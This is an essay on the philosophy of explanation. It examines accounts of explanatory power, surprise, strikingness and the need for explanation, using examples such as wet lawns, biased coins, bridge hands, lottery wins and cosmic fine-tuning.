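Chajewska and Halpern kept explanatory power and prior probability as separate numbers rather than combining them into one. Multiplying them gives the posterior probability again, and then an added detail can never improve an explanation, since "rain and wind" cannot be more probable than "rain". They counted one explanation as at least as good as another if it had at least as much explanatory power and at least as high a prior probability. This ordering is partial because in many pairs one explanation has more explanatory power and the other has a higher prior probability.

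This ordering deals with two of their objections. "It rained and the coin landed heads" has the same explanatory power as "it rained" but a lower prior probability, so it ranks as a worse explanation. A rare disease likewise ranks below a common one that accounts for the symptom equally well.

It does not rank either coin above the other, since each scores higher on one of the two numbers. Chajewska and Halpern say that the user must choose which number matters more, and that such a wide gap may indicate that the prior probabilities are wrong. They also consider a sheltered part of a lawn that rain does not always reach. Rain with a strong wind explains the wet grass there better than rain alone, but is less probable. They think a program should show the user both explanations, which seems sensible in that case.

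In other cases the ordering fails to rank one hypothesis above another when it should. On the original lawn, rain is twice as probable as the sprinkler, yet the ordering does not put rain first, because the sprinkler's explanatory power is 3.17 and rain's is 3.14. The coins are a more serious case. Suppose the person tosses her coin ten times and gets tails every time. The odds are now about 35 million to one that she has the coin biased towards tails. But if the whole run is the explanandum, the prior probabilities are still 0.01 and 0.99, so the ordering ranks neither coin above the other, and this would not change after any number of tails. If she asked only about the tenth toss and treated the other nine as background observations, the ordering would put the coin biased towards tails first, but by then another tail would not be surprising.

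Explanations containing "or" also cause trouble. Chajewska and Halpern imagine four coins, the first two biased towards heads and the last two towards tails. Someone draws one and gets three heads in a row. The obvious explanation is that it was the first or second coin. "The first, the second or the third" is a silly explanation, but it has a higher prior probability, so the ordering does not rank it lower. They conceded that the ordering is too weak and should make more explanations comparable. Halpern and Pearl still had no way to resolve the tension between explanatory power and probability.

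Yuan and colleagues preferred a single number, the generalized Bayes factor, which is the probability of the evidence if the explanation is true divided by its probability if the explanation is false. Rain scores 0.909 / 0.135, or 6.7, the sprinkler 4.2, and both together 3.6, so rain ranks first. Irrelevant details now lower the score, so adding "the coin landed heads" to "it rained" reduces it from 6.7 to 4.1.

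With the bag of coins, however, their measure strongly favours the hypothesis with more explanatory power. The coin biased towards tails scores 9 and a coin biased towards heads scores 0.11, although the person almost certainly drew a coin biased towards heads. The measure shows how strongly the evidence favours a hypothesis, but not whether to believe it.

### More than one way to give up a belief

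All of these calculations except the ranking by posterior probability start from the contracted state. Chajewska and Halpern's fifth objection is that contraction is hard to compute and, worse, has no unique result. Gärdenfors laid down rules for contraction, including one that giving up a belief one does not hold should change nothing. But several contracted states can satisfy all the rules, and the same fact may have a different surprise value in each.

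In the lawn example, the surprise value depends heavily on how the observer gives up her belief that the grass is wet. After seeing the wet grass, she gives rain a probability of 0.63. If she deletes the observation and everything she inferred from it, she returns to the original network, where wet grass has a surprise value of 1.79 bits. But contraction is supposed to preserve her other beliefs, including her present opinion about the rain. If she keeps her present probabilities for rain and sprinkler and gives up only the belief that the grass is wet, wet grass has a probability of 0.80 and a surprise value of 0.32 bits.

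Under that alternative, she would keep a conclusion after giving up the evidence for it. If she then saw the grass again, she would count the same evidence twice, raising the probability of rain from 0.63 to 0.71. Halpern and Pearl avoid this problem by treating the contracted state as the one she was in before she observed the fact, so observing it again restores exactly her present beliefs.

But this requirement alone does not determine the surprise value. Her present beliefs, including how probable rain is now that the grass is wet, are compatible with any earlier probability of wet grass. She might have given wet grass a probability of 0.5, for a surprise value of 1 bit, or 0.01, for 6.6 bits, and arrived at the same beliefs about rain and the sprinkler. In the example, we know the earlier probability only because the network supplies it.

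A complete list of what she is certain of would not supply it either. Lindström and Rabinowicz point out that many different probability functions assign probability 1 to exactly the same propositions, and that revising these functions on the same new fact may lead to different beliefs.

For many facts, people also cannot go back to what they believed before learning them. Someone who has known since early childhood that dogs have eyes cannot recall how probable she found it before. She has to imagine not believing it, and the surprise value will depend on what else she imagines giving up. It will be close to zero if she keeps the belief that nearly all mammals have eyes, but it could be almost anything if she gives that up too.

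Páez goes further and argues that after contraction there is often no probability at all. He has no idea whether it rained in the Azores today or whether Bolivia's economy grew by more than 1% in 1987, and he thinks it is rational to suspend judgment rather than pick a number. If so, Gärdenfors's account does not apply to most facts. That seems too pessimistic about his definition of an explanation, which requires only that one probability be higher than another. A person whose probability for rain in the Azores could be anything from 0.2 to 0.8 cannot tell whether the rain's surprise value is 0.3 bits or 2.3, but she can still see that a storm front passing over the islands would make rain more probable, and accept the front as the explanation.

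## Why improbable facts are often unsurprising and expected facts may still need explaining

A fact can have a high surprise value without surprising anyone. In bridge, each player receives 13 of the 52 cards, and there are 635,013,559,600 possible hands, according to Random Services, a website that teaches probability. Any particular hand therefore has a surprise value of about 39 bits, compared with less than 2 for the wet grass. Yet players don't wonder why they were dealt such hands, while the lawn's owner does wonder why the grass is wet.

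### Weaver's surprise index

In 1948, the mathematician Warren Weaver used bridge hands to distinguish rare events from surprising ones. A hand of thirteen spades would astonish everyone at the table, though it is as probable as any other specific hand. The 1935 Science News article *Thirteen Spades* calculated that if all ten million bridge players in the United States dealt 20 hands a day, they would need more than eight years to deal it once. Dealing any particular unremarkable hand would take just as long.

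According to *Model Criticism of Bayesian Networks with Latent Variables* (2013), Weaver considered an event surprising if its probability is small compared with the probabilities of the other possible outcomes. Suppose the outcomes have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ. The surprise index of outcome i is then:

Sᵢ = (p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ²) / pᵢ

The numerator is the average probability of an outcome, weighted by how often each outcome occurs. The index is 1 when the actual outcome is exactly as probable as that average, and it rises as the outcome becomes less probable. Cook (2024), in *A surprising result about surprise index*, applies it to the number of legs on a person chosen at random. Having two legs gives an index of about 1, because nearly everyone has two, and any other number gives a much higher index.

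Let N be the number of possible bridge hands. If the list of outcomes names every hand separately, each has a probability of 1/N. The sum of the squares is N × 1/N², or 1/N, and dividing this by 1/N gives every hand an index of 1. No hand is surprising on this list, not even thirteen spades. If the list instead has only two entries, "thirteen spades" and "any other hand", the sum of the squares is almost exactly 1. Dividing this by 1/N, the probability of thirteen spades, gives that hand an index of about 635 billion.

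The whole difference comes from how someone lists the outcomes. A player could just as well list her own dull hand as one outcome and "any other hand" as the other, and her hand would then score 635 billion too. The formula doesn't determine which outcomes should be listed separately, so an account of surprise has to give a reason for singling out thirteen spades.

### What makes an improbable fact surprising

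In 1982 the philosopher Paul Horwich proposed that a surprising fact casts doubt on the beliefs that made it seem improbable. *Why Do Certain States Of Affairs Call Out For Explanation?* (Baras 2018) illustrates this with two ordinary-looking dice. Ten rolls of one give 1642346124, and ten rolls of the other give 5555555555. If the dice are fair, each sequence has a chance of about 1 in 60 million, but only the fives suggest that the die is unfair. If an observer first put the odds at ten thousand to one against having a die that always lands on five, then after ten fives she should think such a die about 6,000 times more likely than a fair one. A hand of thirteen spades likewise makes people suspect that someone arranged the cards. Science News reported that mathematicians scoffed at how often newspapers reported such hands.

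Horwich also mentioned a rival view of the circumstances, one that would make the fact highly probable. Baras points out that this condition is separate from the loss of confidence. An observation might lower someone's confidence that a die is fair from 0.9 to 0.5 even though she knows of no rival hypothesis that would have led her to expect it. Horwich told Baras that the loss of confidence is what matters.

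George Schlesinger objected, as did Harker (2012), in *A Surprise for Horwich*, that this leaves out some surprises. Suppose an oracle whom the observer trusts completely tells her that the die is fair, and it then lands on five ten times. She has no reason to change her mind about the die, but she will be at least as surprised as before. Baras agrees that she will be. He replies that, given the oracle's assurance, she has no reason to think that the fives have any explanation other than chance. So the objection works against Horwich's idea as an account of surprise, but not as an account of which facts need explaining. (Baras rejects the latter too, on other grounds.)

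Schlesinger proposed that a surprising fact is improbable and also belongs to an improbable type. Baras develops this idea in an article with the same main title as his book, *Calling for Explanation*. If someone rolls a die twenty times, the sequence 12345612345612345612 is exactly as probable as 21454523332651115654. But orderly sequences are far rarer than messy ones, so the die is very unlikely to produce any orderly sequence. Similarly, only four of the 635 billion bridge hands consist of a single suit. This gives us a reason to list a hand of thirteen spades separately and group the ordinary hands together.

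Which types of result a person recognises depends on what she knows. If a ten-sided die lands 314159265359, the sequence looks messy until she recognises the digits of pi. When she judges how probable that type of result was, she also has to set aside her knowledge of the result itself. After a die has landed 343434 and so on for hundreds of rolls, anyone would expect the pattern to continue, but the run still calls for explanation. Baras therefore uses the probability she should have given such a run based on everything she knows about the die except how it landed. Gärdenfors used contraction, the removal of a belief from a set of beliefs, for much the same purpose.

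Several critics doubt that any principle determines which types count. Every fact belongs to a type of which it is the only member, and if such types counted, every improbable fact would be surprising. But nothing would be surprising if only very broad types counted, such as "sequences of twenty numbers", and every fact belongs to one of those too. Schlesinger thought that working scientists recognise the right types at once. Baras adds that people already cope with this problem elsewhere, for example in life insurance. A healthy man of 51 who rarely exercises belongs to many groups with different death rates, and no theory determines which group to use when estimating his chance of living another 11 years. Insurers still calculate such chances well enough to stay in business.

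The comparison with insurers gives Schlesinger only limited support, because insurers can check their groupings against later deaths. Schlesinger's account includes no similar check of how often facts of a given type turn out to have a cause other than chance. Baras admits that until someone says which types count, the account can be made to fit any example, so its success with examples is not very impressive.

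Harker proposed that a surprising fact is improbable and contradicts an expectation, which is close to Peirce's rule. Baras gives the example of a thrown stone that darts up, down, left and right instead of following an arc. Its path is surprising because everyone expected an arc. Order can't explain the surprise, since the path has no pattern.

The difficulty is that every improbable event contradicts at least one very probable claim, namely that it will not happen. A player who picks up a dull hand had very good reason to believe that she would get a different one. Harker could reply that the player had no expectation about that exact hand and expected only some mixture of suits. That seems right, but a mixture of suits is a type of hand, so Harker also needs to say which types count. Baras shows that, with a few extra assumptions, the two accounts pick out the same facts.

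Baras and Na’aman, in *What Makes Something Surprising?*, looked for the missing ingredient in what matters to the person. On their account, a fact merits surprise if she did not expect it, had no good reason to expect it, and it is significant to her. Their main example is a couple, John and Lisa Robinson, who won $533 million in a lottery at odds of 292 million to one. Somebody was going to win, and a stranger has no reason to be surprised that it was the Robinsons. But Baras and Na'aman think that the win would be surprising in each of these versions of the story:

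- The Robinsons are close friends of the person who hears the news.
- They had vowed to give the money to the search for a Covid-19 vaccine, and their gift leads to one.
- Hundreds of years ago, Nostradamus predicted that a couple of that name would win that sum.
- They won on their 53rd anniversary with the 533rd ticket they had ever bought, which they filled out at 5:33 p.m.

The Robinsons' chance of winning is the same in every version. The versions differ in whether the win matters personally, morally, for what people believe about the world, or aesthetically. Baras and Na'aman describe the repeated 5s and 3s as mattering aesthetically. Only the Nostradamus version gives anyone much reason to revise their beliefs, so it is the only one that Horwich's account clearly covers.

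Baras and Na'aman also deny that a surprising fact has to be improbable. In the Fibonacci sequence 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, ..., each number after the first two is the sum of the two before it. The infinite sum 0.01 + 0.001 + 0.0002 + 0.00003 + 0.000005 + 0.0000008 + ... equals exactly 1/89. This is surprising, although standard probability theory gives every mathematical truth a probability of 1.

They also think surprise can come from unstated expectations, which caused trouble for Peirce's example of the eclipse. They would be extremely surprised to meet a pink elephant in the botanical garden outside their office, though the idea had never occurred to them before they wrote the paper. They say this is because they implicitly expected not to find one there. But they don't think surprise always requires a contrary expectation. Someone who has bought half the tickets in a lottery should expect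 neither to win nor to lose, and they think winning would still merit some surprise.

A referee for Baras and Na'aman suggested that winning a million dollars is no more surprising than winning one dollar at the same odds, only more delightful. They replied that surprise is a felt emotion and that it would be out of place to feel it as strongly about one dollar. This reply is not decisive, because the referee could say that the stronger feeling is delight. The same disagreement affects how to interpret a 1989 study in which Ruma Falk found that people are more surprised by their own coincidences than by other people's. Some psychologists call this a bias, since the probabilities may be the same. Baras and Na'aman think the extra surprise is usually fitting, because a person's own coincidences matter more to her.

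Surprise may be a poor guide to which facts need explaining. A woman whose friends win the lottery has good reason to be surprised, but no more reason than a stranger to look for a cause other than chance.

### Patterns where people expected randomness

*Seeing Patterns in Randomness* (Maguire, Moser and colleagues, 2019) argues that people are surprised when they notice a pattern where they expected only randomness. In 2009 the Bulgarian national lottery drew the same six numbers twice in a row. Officials insisted that nobody could have manipulated the draw, but the authorities set up a commission to investigate.

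Maguire and colleagues define patterns precisely using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given piece of data. Suppose someone tosses a coin thirty times and writes 1 for heads and 0 for tails. If the result is messy, the shortest program has to contain the whole string, whereas a short instruction to print thirty zeros is enough if every toss lands tails. A string is random in this sense if no program shorter than the string produces it.

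This definition partly solves Schlesinger's problem, because it explains why orderly results are rare. There are about a billion strings of thirty binary digits but only about a million programs of fewer than twenty digits, so at most one string in a thousand can have a program that short. Anyone can therefore show that strings with a short program are an improbable type, without relying on a scientist's judgment of what looks orderly.

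*A structural model of intuitive probability* (2011) applies a similar idea to the mileage display in a car. Describing a typical five-digit number requires specifying all five digits, while describing 33333 requires specifying only one and saying that it repeats. This makes 33333 four digits simpler than expected, which the model converts into a subjective probability of 1 in 10,000. That is also the chance that a random five-digit number consists of a single repeated digit.

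Maguire and colleagues' formal measure may be able to account for the stone that darts about, which seems to be a counterexample because it moves randomly where people expected a pattern. The measure compares how improbable an observation is, given what the observer assumes, with the length of its shortest description. The stone's path needs a long description, but it is so improbable under the laws of motion that the gap could still be large.

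A more serious problem is that the length of the shortest program depends on the programming language. Changing the language changes the length by at most a fixed amount, which hardly matters for a long string but may matter a great deal for six lottery numbers or thirteen cards. The length also does not depend on what the observer knows. A short program can print a million digits of pi, but they will look random to anyone who does not recognise them.

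A pattern can also surprise people without needing an explanation. Maguire and colleagues give the example of a cloud in the shape of a dog, which surprises people at first but which they dismiss as a fluke after some thought. They use it against a theory by Pierre Baldi and Laurent Itti, who measure surprise by how much an observation changes a person's beliefs. The cloud changes hardly any beliefs, so it would score low on this measure. Maguire and colleagues conclude that people detect surprise before they work out what to make of it. If so, surprise helps people notice where an explanation might be needed, but they still have to find out whether it is. The car's display is an even clearer case. Children get excited when it reaches 33333, but everyone in the car knows that it does so because it showed 33332 before.

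### Familiar facts and their alternatives

Some facts that nobody finds surprising still seem to need explaining. People expect a clear daytime sky to be blue, yet it makes sense to ask why it is. Air scatters blue light several times more strongly than red light, so blue light reaches the eye from every part of the sky. Grimm gives the example of a bicycle wheel that always squeaks. Its owner expects the squeak but still wants to know what causes it.

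In *Determinants and Consequences of the Need for Explanation*, Liquin and Lombrozo found only two theories that directly address what makes a fact need explaining, one by Grimm and the other by the philosophers Wong and Yudell.

Defenders of surprise could say that the relevant probability is the one a person would have given the fact before she first learned of it. Grimm answers with the example of someone who has only ever seen green leaves. One autumn she sees leaves turn gold, is surprised, and asks why. But the following summer she may also ask why the leaves are green rather than gold. Grimm doubts that there was ever a time when she could sensibly have estimated how likely leaves were to be green. Their greenness is no more surprising than it was, but she asks about it now because she knows that leaves can be another colour.

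Grimm concludes that a fact needs explaining for someone when she has a sense that things might have been otherwise. She is puzzled by the fact together with a foil, an alternative that did not occur. Explaining the fact requires identifying what made the difference between the two. For example, if the corn in a field grows to between 6 and 8 feet, she might ask why one stalk is 7 feet tall rather than 8. Unevenly spread fertiliser or pests might have made the difference. She would not ask why the stalk isn't 7,000 feet tall, because she doesn't believe corn can grow that high.

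Which alternatives a person considers therefore depends on what she thinks things are capable of. When a brick shatters a window, most observers will see no point in asking why the window did not turn into a frog. Grimm imagines an observer, Harry, who grew up among people who believe in magic. Harry takes the question seriously and answers that someone had sprinkled the brick with newt's oil.

This account explains why people can ask about the sky, the wheel and the leaves, but it seems to cover too many facts. Trees of the same species grow to different heights, and a conference room could easily have held one more chair or one fewer. Hardly anyone wants an explanation of these facts. Grimm separates practical needs from intellectual ones. A leaky roof, for example, matters to the person who lives under it and to few others. But this distinction doesn't explain why the number of chairs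 fails to arouse even idle curiosity. Grimm says only that the height of the corn "might" arouse it. His condition seems to settle when a why-question makes sense, but a person needs some further reason to ask it. Aliseda's notion of novelty is similar in this respect.

Grimm treats surprise as a sign of a different kind of puzzlement. Someone who asks why the tide is low rather than high already knew it could be either, and wants to know what makes the difference. But if she observes something she would have ruled out beforehand, either she was wrong about what is possible or she has misunderstood the situation. She has to correct that mistake, and learning what makes the difference between known alternatives will not do that.

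### Departures from what people treat as natural

Wong and Yudell argued in 2015 that a fact needs explaining when it does not fit a person's "map", the concepts and beliefs through which she understands the world. In their main example, as retold by Liquin and Lombrozo, a man opens a fortune cookie that says he will win the lottery the next day, and he does. An ordinary lottery win is just as improbable, but it fits most people's map because they know that lotteries have winners chosen at random. A win predicted by a fortune cookie doesn't fit, because the same people believe that fortune cookies can't predict anything.

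If the winner trusts fortune cookies, his win fits his map, and he will think he already knows why it happened. His colleagues, whose map is different, will want to know whether somebody rigged the draw. Wong and Yudell meant their account to identify which facts people have good reason to explain, but here it seems too lenient toward people with bad maps. On their account, someone who believed in enough magic would never have a reason to ask about anything. It would be better to say that such a person has a reason to ask but can't see it, although that requires a standard for judging which maps are better.

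Liquin and Lombrozo point out that Grimm, like Wong and Yudell, was quick to reject surprise because he equated surprising events with improbable ones. On richer accounts of surprise, a fact that does not fit Wong and Yudell's map is very nearly a surprising one. The fortune cookie example closely resembles Baras and Na'aman's story about Nostradamus, which they class as surprising because it challenges people's beliefs about what humans can do. Wong and Yudell's view is also close to Gärdenfors's, since a fact that does not fit the map conflicts with other things the person believes.

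But the idea of a map helps show how an expected fact can cause such a conflict. The owner of the bicycle expects her wheel to squeak because it squeaked yesterday, but the squeak doesn't fit her belief that a wheel in good order runs quietly. The blue sky becomes puzzling in a similar way once someone notices that the air in a room has no colour. Learning more can also raise questions that a person could hardly have asked before. Someone who has just learned that the sky is blue because of how air scatters light might ask why it isn't violet, since air scatters violet light even more strongly. The reason is that sunlight contains less violet than blue, and human eyes are less sensitive to violet.

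In *Foresight and Understanding* (1961), the philosopher Stephen Toulmin argued that each science treats some kinds of behaviour as natural and explains only the departures from them. He called these standards of natural behaviour "ideals of natural order". For Aristotle, a cart moves because a horse pulls it and comes to rest when the horse stops. Rest needed no explanation, but continued motion did, so Aristotle's followers had trouble with arrows, which keep flying after they leave the bow. For Newton, a body keeps moving in a straight line at a constant speed unless a force acts on it. A Newtonian therefore has to explain why the arrow slows down and falls, but not why it keeps going.

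A science may treat as natural something that nobody ever sees. In Newtonian physics, a body naturally keeps moving in a straight line for ever, but nothing on earth does this, and it would be wrong to expect it of a cart. Conversely, an expected motion may still need explaining. Aristotle held that heavenly bodies naturally move in circles, so he needed no force to bend the moon's path. After Newton, physicists needed gravity to explain why the moon did not fly off in a straight line. Astronomers had already been predicting the moon's position for centuries, so its orbit came to need a force because the standard of natural motion had changed, not because the orbit had become less expected.

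Toulmin's idea also helps explain why the number of chairs in the conference room usually isn't puzzling. Most people have no standard for how many there should be, so no ordinary number counts as a departure. A caretaker who always sets out twelve does have a standard, and if she finds thirteen, she will ask why. The idea works less well for questions about the standard itself. Why bodies keep moving at all seems a sensible question, even though their continued motion is the starting point in Newton's physics.

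### How far surprise and the need for explanation come apart

The philosopher Martin Smith argues that it is rational to be surprised by an event if and only if the event requires investigation and explanation. In Tom Stoppard's play *Rosencrantz and Guildenstern Are Dead*, a coin lands heads 92 times in a row. Smith argues that if the coin is fair, nobody should be surprised. He reasons that no single head is surprising, and that if two independent events are each unsurprising, it is also unsurprising that both occur.

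Baras and Na'aman reject Smith's principle for two reasons. A person has no more reason to expect tails than heads on any one toss, but she has overwhelming reason not to expect 92 heads in a row, which have a chance of about 1 in 5,000 trillion trillion. Events that are insignificant separately can also be significant together. It hardly matters that Elizabeth Bennet attended a particular ball, or that Mr Darcy did, but it matters a good deal to *Pride and Prejudice* that they attended the same one. Baras and Na'aman seem to be right, because on Smith's principle a fair coin could never do anything surprising, however long it went on landing heads. The 92 heads are surprising, but if the coin is fair, they have no explanation other than chance.

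An unsurprising fact can also call for explanation. If a coin has landed heads a thousand times in a row, nobody will be surprised when it does so again, but Baras points out that there is no less reason to think that something is causing the heads. This example is less damaging to the thesis about surprise than it looks. The observer has merely got used to the coin. If she sets aside everything she has seen it do, as Gärdenfors's contraction requires, the whole run is as surprising as ever. (Contraction does not make the 92 heads any less of a problem, because they too are improbable in the contracted state.)

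The moon is harder to deal with in this way. As with the belief that dogs have eyes, the surprise value of its orbit depends on what else a physicist gives up along with her belief in it. The orbit is very surprising if she keeps the law that bodies move in straight lines and gives up everything she knows about gravity. If she decided always to keep whatever her science treats as natural, she would be using Toulmin's standard to decide what is surprising, so she could not rely on surprise to determine that the orbit needs explaining.

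## Whether a striking fact is unlikely to be due to chance

Nobody who watched a coin land heads 92 times in a row would still believe it was fair. Many philosophers think that some facts have a special feature, strikingness, which makes it unreasonable to attribute them to chance. Baras (2019) named this view the striking principle in *A strike against a striking principle* and argued that nobody has good reason to accept it. Derek Parfit used the principle to argue that there are many universes, Roger White that there is a God, and Hartry Field that there are no mathematical facts independent of human minds.

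The principle combines two claims:

- Some facts are striking and others are not, or at least some are more striking than others.
- If a theory implies that a striking fact has no explanation other than chance, that is a reason to reject the theory or to doubt the fact. The more striking the fact, the stronger the reason.

Suppose a friend reports that a monkey at a computer typed "My name is Curious George". Either the friend is not telling the truth or the monkey was not hitting keys at random. If the friend had reported a line of gibberish, nobody would doubt that the friend was telling the truth or that the monkey was typing at random. Baras's other examples include pebbles on an Alaskan shore that all lie in rings, and a couple, John and Judy, who turn up at the same cafés and museums for a year.

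The principle would be empty if "striking" only meant "hard to attribute to chance". Its defenders therefore have to say what else makes a fact striking, and they face the same difficulty as Schlesinger, who could not say which types of result make a fact surprising.

### A hundred alternating tosses

Suppose a coin lands heads, tails, heads, tails, and so on for 100 tosses. If the coin is fair, the probability of this sequence is 1 in 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 1.3 million trillion trillion. Any particular jumbled sequence of 100 tosses is just as improbable, but only the alternating one would convince people that something was wrong with the coin. The difference may be that the alternating sequence is striking.

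Baras accounts for it with ordinary probability theory, developing an idea of Horwich's. Let E be the sequence, and let "fair" mean that heads and tails are equally likely and that no toss affects another. After seeing E, a person should think the coin more likely unfair than fair if and only if:

P(fair) / P(not fair) < P(E | not fair) / P(E | fair)

The left side is the odds she gave that the coin was fair before she saw it tossed. The right side is how many times more probable the sequence is if the coin is not fair than if it is fair, which is the generalized Bayes factor for "not fair". The rule follows from Bayes's theorem, because the probability of each hypothesis given E is proportional to its prior probability multiplied by the probability of E if that hypothesis is true.

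Suppose she starts with a probability of one in a million that the coin is not fair. Suppose she also thinks that an unfair coin has a one in a thousand chance of alternating like this. (Both numbers are invented.) The table compares the alternating sequence with one particular jumbled sequence:

| | Alternating sequence | Jumbled sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Prior odds that the coin is fair | 999,999 to 1 | 999,999 to 1 |
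| Probability if fair | 8 × 10⁻³¹ | 8 × 10⁻³¹ |
| Probability if not fair | 0.001 | about 8 × 10⁻³¹ |
| Right side of the rule | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | about 1 |
| Odds after the tosses | about 10²¹ to 1 that it is not fair | about a million to 1 that it is fair |

Her exact numbers hardly matter. If she had put the chance of an unfair coin at one in a trillion, and the chance that such a coin alternates at one in a billion, she would still have to conclude that the coin was not fair. With the original numbers, 30 alternating tosses are just enough to make an unfair coin more likely than a fair one.

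According to Baras, general knowledge about the world is enough, even if she doesn't know what makes the coin alternate. Natural constraints often produce simple patterns, and people who interfere with things tend to produce results that mean something to people. An unfair coin is therefore much more likely to alternate than to produce any particular jumble. She has no similar reason to expect an unfair coin to produce the jumbled sequence rather than another jumble.

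For any jumble, some hypothesis would make it certain. Baras, for example, imagines a demon with a special liking for one string of gibberish. But a person has no more reason to believe in a demon who likes this sequence of tosses than in one who likes any other. She therefore has to divide the small probability she gives to there being a demon with a favourite sequence among 2¹⁰⁰ possible favourites. Seeing the sequence multiplies the probability of the matching demon by 2¹⁰⁰, which only brings it back up to the small probability she started with.

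The calculation also works for Baras's darting stone, whose path needs explaining although it is as disorderly as any jumble of heads and tails. An ordinary coin usually produces a jumble, but an ordinary stone has almost no chance of flying like that. If something unusual is acting on the stone, the path is far more probable, even if it is only one of millions the stone might have taken. Baras adds that people with no experience of how objects normally move would probably see nothing to explain. Whether a fact is striking therefore depends partly on what the observer knows.

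Baras argues that the striking principle has lost its support, though it hasn't been proved false. Philosophers always introduce it with examples like these, and rules of probability that they already accept explain the examples equally well. A defender could reply that the principle is a handy summary of such calculations. Baras thinks the summary is vaguer than the calculations and tempts people to go beyond familiar cases, such as coins and tricksters, and apply it where they have no relevant experience, such as the beginning of a universe. David Hume raised a similar objection to an older argument that the world must have had a designer.

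Baras also considers a more modest rule that does not rely on strikingness, under which we have some reason to prefer a theory that explains a fact over a rival that leaves it unexplained. He accepts that this may be a reason, but often a very weak one. Suppose repeated rolls of a die give 621626526626412. The theory that an invisible being loves this sequence and controls the die would explain the result, and the theory that the die is ordinary would not, but hardly anyone would start believing in the being.

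### Whether past experience is enough

In his 2024 review of *Calling for Explanation*, Harjit Bhogal doubts that experience is enough to justify the belief that striking patterns are unlikely to be due to chance. He has never seen a coin alternate for long, and he thinks every simple pattern of tosses he has seen was due to chance. Baras can appeal to broader experience of patterns and their causes, but Bhogal suspects that this is circular. He compares it to the claim that, historically, simpler scientific theories have more often been true. Scientists accepted many of those theories partly because they were simple, so the historical record cannot show that they were right to prefer simplicity. Similarly, if people conclude that patterns have causes partly because the patterns strike them, their many past conclusions do not justify reasoning that way.

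Bhogal's charge of circularity does not hold for every pattern. In the first chapter of his book, Baras describes shaking a container of stones and finding each time that the small ones end up at the bottom. Anyone can test for a cause by changing the sizes of the stones or watching the small ones slip through the gaps. People have also caught cheats and examined their loaded dice. These discoveries rest on evidence other than the pattern, so they can support the general belief that striking patterns are unlikely to be due to chance. The charge is stronger when the only evidence for a cause is that it would explain the pattern.

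His main scientific example is the background radiation that Penzias and Wilson detected. As Bhogal explains in *What's the Coincidence in Debunking?*, it has almost the same temperature everywhere, 2.725 degrees above absolute zero. Things normally reach the same temperature by exchanging heat. But according to the Big Bang theory that was standard in the 1960s and 1970s, some regions were too far apart for even light to have passed between them. That theory could explain the uniform temperature only by assuming that the universe began in a very particular state. Physicists saw this as a serious problem, and it helped motivate the theory of inflation. According to this theory, the universe expanded extremely fast very early on, and distant regions had once been close enough to exchange heat.

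Bhogal points out that a random-looking spread of temperatures would not have bothered anyone, although the older theory would also have had to trace that spread to a particular starting state. He concludes that some parts of the evidence are more important to explain than others, and he finds it hard to see how probability and past experience alone could account for the difference.

Baras could answer that the radiation is like the coin. People have seen countless things settle to the same temperature, so they should expect uniformity if some process evened out the early universe. This explains why a random-looking spread would have been less troubling. But the calculation also requires the probability of a uniform temperature without such a process. To get that, physicists must assign probabilities to the ways the universe might have begun, and they have no experience of other beginnings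 to go by.

Baras admits that his account does not cover everything. In one imaginary case, physicists magnify subatomic particles and find a beautiful poem in a familiar language on every one. The poems would obviously need explaining, yet nobody has observations that would justify a prior probability for any hypothesis about them. He is also troubled by certain mathematical facts, about which he writes, "I don't really know what to say here." He denies that these cases justify the striking principle, just as gaps in scientific knowledge do not prove that a god exists.

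Bhogal accepts that reply but uses it to criticize the rest of the book. In one chapter, Baras rejects eleven accounts of strikingness, some of them because of a few awkward examples. If unsolved cases do not refute Baras's own account, they may not refute all of his rivals' accounts either. This is a good reason not to abandon the concept of strikingness, but the concept still lacks a definition.

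### Stable explanations

The older Big Bang theory offered only an unsatisfying explanation of the uniform temperature, which was that the right starting state would have led to it. A full list of the coin's positions and speeds would be an unsatisfying explanation of why it alternated, too. Roger White, in *Explanation as a Guide to Induction* (2005), argued that a good explanation in such cases has to be stable, meaning that the result would still have happened if the details had been somewhat different. A mechanism that turns the coin over between tosses gives a stable explanation, but the list doesn't, because a slightly harder flick on the seventeenth toss could have broken the pattern.

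Bhogal's example shows why results may match by coincidence even when they have a common cause. Two people each toss a coin at home once a day, and their results always match. The Big Bang is a cause of both coins' results, but the match is still a coincidence. White's idea would explain why, since the results would probably not have matched if the early universe had been slightly different.

Stability describes what sort of explanation people want, but it doesn't determine which facts need one. A jumbled sequence of tosses also has no stable explanation, and nobody minds. Stability also fits easily into Baras's calculation. The hypothesis that a mechanism produced the alternation makes it probable without specifying much, so the hypothesis's prior probability need not be tiny. The list of positions and speeds makes the alternation certain, but if the coin is fair, the list was at least as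 improbable as the sequence.

### Physical constants suited to life

The theories of modern physics do not determine the values of some constants, such as the strength of gravity. Many physicists and philosophers hold that intelligent life could have arisen only if several of these constants fell within very narrow ranges, and they call this fine-tuning. Fumagalli (2025), in *The Universe's Fine-Tuning Does Call for Explanation*, quotes the philosopher Robin Collins's estimate that if gravity had been stronger or weaker by one part in 10⁶⁰, the universe would have collapsed too soon for life to evolve or expanded too fast for stars to form.

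Fumagalli sets out the argument from fine-tuning as follows:

1. The universe is fine-tuned for intelligent life.
2. Fine-tuning is much more probable if something other than chance alone accounts for it.
3. If both of these are true, we should reject chance.
4. So fine-tuning needs an explanation other than chance.

Defenders of the argument disagree about what that explanation is. Some propose a designer. Others propose a vast number of universes with different constants, a few of which would suit life. Still others expect a future physical theory to account for the constants. Fumagalli does not take a side.

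The third step is too strong. With the numbers used for the coin, 20 alternating tosses are about a thousand times more probable if the coin is not fair, but the odds are still about 950 to 1 that it is fair. Whether to reject chance also depends on how plausible the alternatives were beforehand. Fumagalli allows for this elsewhere by requiring plausible alternatives. He could add that with a likelihood ratio anywhere near 10⁶⁰, even extremely doubtful alternatives would end up more probable than chance.

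The ratio is harder to establish. "One part in 10⁶⁰" compares a narrow range of values with the actual value, and it becomes a probability only if we know how likely gravity was to take each value. If a constant could have had any value up to infinity, probability can't be spread evenly over the possibilities, because the probabilities of equal stretches of values would add up to zero if each were zero and to infinity if each were positive, instead of to one. Fumagalli replies that physical theory may limit the range, for instance because current equations stop making sense beyond certain values. He also takes the probabilities to express reasonable degrees of belief rather than facts about how universes form. Limiting the range helps, but people still have to decide how to distribute their belief within it, and they can observe only one universe.

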